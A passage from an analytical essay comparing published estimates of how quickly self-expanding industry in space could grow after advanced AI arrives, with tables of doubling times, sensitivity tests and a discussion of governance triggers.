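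Hassabis gave a later date in a February interview with Fortune (2026). He expected a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years (2036 to 2041). He expected travel to the stars to follow new materials and energy sources, but did not say when. Neither interview includes an estimate for factories or mines in the solar system.

Elon Musk's claims are closer to the milestones. In February 2026 he wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which it could potentially do in less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than 20. On that timeline, the lunar city would pass milestone A, the first factory in space that expands itself, by early 2036 if it grew mainly from lunar material. Musk did not tie the date to any AI event, and SpaceX has already missed his earlier date for Mars.

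Both men have an interest in predicting early dates, since they need investors, customers and engineers to believe that their companies' products will soon change the world. They also know more than most outside forecasters about what their own engineers can do, but this helps much more in predicting the next launch or model than in predicting lunar factories, which no company has yet tried to build.

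## Comparing the estimates on one scale

Few of the estimates measure the same interval. Some start from an AI event and others from a machine already working on the Moon or Mercury, and their endpoints range from an invention to a dismantled planet. In the table, an asterisk marks a number calculated from the source's figures, and an empty cell means the source gives no figure.

| Estimate | Kind of evidence | Starting event | Milestone or other endpoint | Delay before growth | Doubling time | Stated total |
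|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Molecular manufacturing | One replicator with unlimited chemicals | Beyond C | | 17 minutes | 2 days |
| Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement | Superhuman AI agents | Inventions only | | | 1 to 2 years |
| Parrack and Moorhouse for Forethought, 2026 | Cost study | No AI event | Orbital data centres as cheap as those on Earth | | | 3 to 5 years |
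| Kokotajlo, reply to Stone | Physical calculation | Million-tonne colony at work | C (all of Mercury) | | 1 month | 4 years |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Scenario | Superintelligence | B | 2 to 3 years* | 2 months* | Up to 7 years* |
| Davidson and Hadshar for Forethought, 2025 | Economic model | AI that controls robots as well as people control their bodies | Earth only | | About 1 year | |
| Binder, 2026 | Economic model | AGI | Earth only | Several years | About 1 year | |
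| Metzger and colleagues, 2013 | Factory design | First landing | 40,000 tonnes, between A and B | | 2 years* | 20 years |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013 | Physical calculation | One square kilometre of panels on Mercury | C (all of Mercury) | | 7 months* | 31 years |
| Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982 | Factory design | 100-tonne seed at work on the Moon | B | | 1.4 to 2 years* | 33 to 48 years* |
| Smith, 2021 | Physical calculation | Start of construction at Mars | B* | | | 50 years |
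| Stone, forum post | Physical calculation and judgement | Start of construction | C | | | 20 to 60 years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Diffusion argument | AI without a discontinuity | Earth only | | | Decades |
| *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, 2019 | Historical growth rate | Start of 3.5% growth | One-eighth of the solar system's resources | | 20 years | 400 years |
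| will_aldred, 2024 | Forecasting platform | AGI | Start of work on C | | | 0.3% chance within 5 years |

The delay column is nearly empty because only *AI 2027* gives a time from an AI event to one of the three milestones. The delay and doubling time for *AI 2027* are both inferred from a story. Binder's figure of several years is how long total production on Earth takes to double once, not how long it takes to get a factory working in space.

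### What the choice of milestone hides

Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years and the NASA team's 33 cover very different amounts of growth. The Mercury swarm doubles about 55 times in its 31 years, while the lunar factories, even when they cooperate, double only about 23 times in their 33. At the same growth rate, the factories would take about 86 years to match the mass of Mercury.

Metzger and colleagues' estimate is closer to Armstrong and Sandberg's than it looks. Metzger and colleagues expect their lunar industry to have millions of times the industrial capacity of the United States "within another few decades". If its mass tripled every year after the first 20 years, as they assume its energy use will, it would grow from 40,000 tonnes to the mass of Mercury in another 33 years, or 53 in total. That is 22 years longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's figure, and the 20 years of slow early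 growth account for nearly all of the difference. After those 20 years, both industries double about every seven months.

How much the choice of milestone matters depends on the kind of growth. Starting from a 1,000-tonne seed, it takes about 20 doublings to reach milestone B (a billion tonnes of equipment) and about 58 to reach the mass of Mercury.

| Growth from 1,000 tonnes | Milestone B | Mass of Mercury |
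|---|---|---|
| Doubling every month | 1.7 years | 4.9 years |
| Doubling every year | 20 years | 58 years |
| 95% closure, with 10,000 tonnes of imports a year | 5,000 years | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ years |

The larger goal takes about three times as long as the smaller one if the industry doubles steadily, but 330 billion times as long if imports are fixed, because the industry then adds the same mass every year. Two forecasters who agree about the first lunar factory could therefore give very different dates for a swarm simply because one expects imports to limit growth.

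Freitas and Merkle describe a similar comparison by the Telefactors Working Group, which studied space automation for NASA. The group calculated that a 100-ton lunar plant that could not copy itself would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells for power satellites. If the plant and its copies doubled in number every two years while also making cells, they would take about 22 years. A billion tons would take the single plant six million years and the self-copying plants 42 years.

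### A 0.3% chance and a wait of decades

The Metaculus forecast of 0.3% is compatible with Stone's estimate of 20 to 60 years. The forecast is the probability that construction will have begun within five years of AGI, while Stone estimates how long construction takes. If AGI arrived in 2030, work on a swarm started in 2045 and the job took 40 years, Stone's estimate would be right and the Metaculus question would resolve to no.

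The forecast also says little about when construction is likely to start. If the chance were the same every year, 0.3% over five years would imply a median wait of about 1,150 years. But the chance should rise as industry grows. A forecaster with a median of 30 years, who is 80% sure that the wait will be between 13 and 69 years, would also give about 0.3% for the first five. (This assumes that the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

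The forecast conflicts with the fastest estimates. If someone thought there was a one-in-ten chance that machines in space would be doubling every month within three years of AGI, they would probably put the chance of a swarm at several per cent, unless they were confident that nobody would want one so soon.

### A trigger measured in money

MacAskill suggests triggering rules on resources in space when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, a proposal that also appears in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. This threshold does not match milestone A, B or C.

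The World Economic Forum and McKinsey's broad count implies that the space economy was 0.6% of the world economy in 2023. If the space economy grew by 9% a year and the world economy by 5%, that share would pass 1% in about 2037. If the count excluded businesses that only use satellites, the share would be about 0.4% in 2035 and would reach 1% around 2060 at the same growth rates, more than 20 years later.

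An industrial explosion would make the date even harder to predict, because Earth's economy would be growing too. Milestone B roughly matches the scale of heavy industry on Earth today. Suppose, very crudely, that the value of industry in both places is proportional to its mass:

- If industry on Earth had doubled three times, space industry would reach 1% of it at 80 million tonnes, between three and four doublings before milestone B.
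- If industry on Earth had doubled ten times, space industry would reach 1% of it at about 10 billion tonnes, more than three doublings after milestone B.

Binder does not convert his growth rates into GDP because an industrial explosion would disrupt the prices that the conversion relies on. A trigger based on GDP could therefore become unreliable during such an explosion, when governments would need it.

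They might also have little time to act on it. If Earth's economy had stopped growing, a space economy 1% as large would match it in fewer than seven doublings. That would take about seven years if the space economy doubled every year and about seven months if it doubled every month.

MacAskill's other suggested trigger is the start of an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress. This would probably come years before the first self-expanding factory in space, so governments would have more time, but they would have to restrict an industry that did not yet exist.

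### Changing one assumption at a time

To find out which assumptions matter most, we start with a base case in which a 1,000-tonne seed begins work ten years after AGI and doubles every year, with no shortage of imports. It reaches milestone B 30 years after AGI, or 11.7 years after if it doubles every month instead. The ten-year delay is a round number for illustration, since no one has estimated it properly.

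Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Values tried | Years to endpoint, yearly doubling | Years to endpoint, monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base case | 30 | 11.7 |
| Closure, with fixed imports | 95%, with 10,000 tonnes a year | About 5,000 | About 5,000 |
| Doubling time | One week to 5.4 years | 10.4 to 118 | 10.4 to 118 |
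| Milestone | A to C | 10 to 62 | 10 to 14.3 |
| Delay | 3 to 30 years | 23 to 50 | 4.7 to 31.7 |
| Acceleration | Faster after every three doublings, or a slow start | 16 to 34 | 11.7 to 17.5 |
| Starting event | Superintelligence, or "weakly general" AI | 19 to 33 | 0.7 to 14.7 |
| Closure, with growing imports | 95%, with imports growing 25% a year | 42 | 42 |

In the acceleration row, the low figures assume that the doubling time halves after every three doublings but never falls below a month. The high figures assume that the first two doublings take six years in total, as Binder estimates for electricity. In the starting-event row, superintelligence comes 11 years after AGI, the longest gap between the likelier dates in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*. Weakly general AI comes three years before AGI, as in the Metaculus medians.

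The rows are ordered by their effect when the seed doubles yearly. Closure has by far the largest effect, but only if Earth never sends more than 10,000 tonnes a year. A society that wanted a billion tonnes of equipment in space would probably send more each year. If imports grew by 25% annually, 95% closure would add only 12 years.

Doubling time is therefore the most important assumption when imports are plentiful or growing. Its range in the table is wide because it runs from hopes for molecular manufacturing to the slower of the two main lunar cases by Metzger and colleagues. Doubling time still matters most if each input changes by the same proportion. In the case with a one-year doubling time, halving that time saves ten years, halving the delay saves five, and doubling the mass of the seed saves one.

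The order changes if machines double every month. The choice of milestone then changes the total by only about four years, while the delay changes it by 27. Limiting import growth to 25% a year also has a much larger effect, lengthening the total from 11.7 years to 42. If machines are very fast, the size of the swarm therefore matters less than how long the first seed takes and how quickly Earth can supply parts.

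The choice of starting event changes the length of an estimate but not the date it implies. In the monthly case, the same billion tonnes of equipment is finished 11.7 years after AGI, nearly 15 years after weakly general AI, or about eight months after superintelligence. Forecasters who count from different events could therefore expect the equipment in the same year and still appear to disagree about whether it will take months or more than a decade.

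### Disagreements about facts

Forecasters can remove differences over the starting event and the milestone by agreeing on definitions, but they need evidence to determine how many rounds of testing a seed needs, how much of itself a factory can make, and how fast its machines can work.

Some arguments mix up how fast today's equipment could grow with how fast an economy could grow if its equipment already suited rapid growth. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* thought that the most advanced chips could be the main obstacle to growth, because doubling their production every year with current technology might be difficult. The reply drew this distinction. Binder's yearly doubling is an estimate of the second rate, so a shortage of chip factories in the first few years would not contradict it.

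*The AI industrial explosion, part 4* calculates how long each industry's equipment would take to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it needs from other industries. The time is about ten days for computing hardware and 1.6 years for electricity from today's solar panels. On these figures, power limits growth long before chips do. But part 4 acknowledges that robots and chips need long supply chains that are hard to assess from first principles.

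Part 4 describes a solar power system with very light, short-lived panels. It could double in ten days to a month, even if materials spent up to 12 days in transit at each step. In space the trips could be much longer. With a three-month delay between making equipment and using it, machines that could otherwise double every month would take about 2.4 months to double. Machines three times as fast, which could otherwise double every ten days, would still take about 1.4 months.

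Another factual dispute is about machine size. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* calculated that a machine shop one-fifth the normal size could double every five weeks, because small machines finish most jobs sooner, so 20 doublings would take less than two years. The reader noted that ovens, heat flow and electric motors do not speed up in the same way. This exception could matter a lot on the Moon, where extracting elements from soil uses most of the power in the NASA design and much of that work requires heat. Engineers could test the idea by building a small machine shop on Earth and timing how long it takes to make its own parts.

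The importance of heat on Mercury depends on the milestone. The heat limit in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* is a strong objection to removing the whole planet in 31 years, but a much weaker objection to building a swarm of very light collectors. Two people could therefore agree completely about the heat and still give dates centuries apart for a swarm.

### Estimates that share assumptions

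Several of the estimates are related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The NASA team's lunar factory influenced much of the later work, but the team assumed the factory's two main figures, a one-year copying time and a 100-ton seed, rather than deriving them from its design. According to Freitas and Merkle, the team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly land that much.

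The three swarm estimates, by Armstrong and Sandberg, Stone, and Kokotajlo, are better understood as one line of work with different inputs. Armstrong and Sandberg cite the NASA factory to support their assumption that people can automate any task, including building factories. They took the upper limit for their replicator's mass from the interstellar probe by Freitas, who also co-edited the NASA study. Stone adapted their Mercury model, and Kokotajlo's four years is a quick recalculation in reply to Stone.

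Metzger and colleagues also start from the NASA study but add some evidence of their own. Their first excavators have a mass of only 0.35 tonnes, compared with 4.4 tons for the mining robots in the NASA seed, and they based this lower figure partly on machines that engineers had built and tested on Earth. This evidence supports a lighter seed, but not a particular doubling time.

The two economic estimates are even less independent of each other. Binder suggested Davidson and Hadshar's main method, and Davidson commented on Binder's own series, which grew out of a project that Karnofsky started. A doubling time of about a year could still be right, but because of these links the second estimate adds little to the first.

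Estimates from unrelated people can also share a mistake. Armstrong and Sandberg, Kokotajlo, Binder and Drexler all assume that the growing industry never runs short of something it cannot make. Binder has the best grounds for this, because his model covers a whole economy on Earth. If a small industry in space cannot make everything it needs, all the estimates based on this assumption will be too short. Binder's yearly doubling and the NASA design share a bias in the other direction. Both rely mostly on the technology of their own time, so they could be too slow if AI invents much better machines.

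Denain and Rivière provide the most independent check on yearly doubling because they used production figures and past surges in demand instead of input-output tables or lunar designs. They warn that output can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open. Their estimate of 10 to 16 months for some robots after a jump in demand is close to Binder's figure, but it depends on human workers and existing suppliers, which a factory on the Moon would not have nearby.
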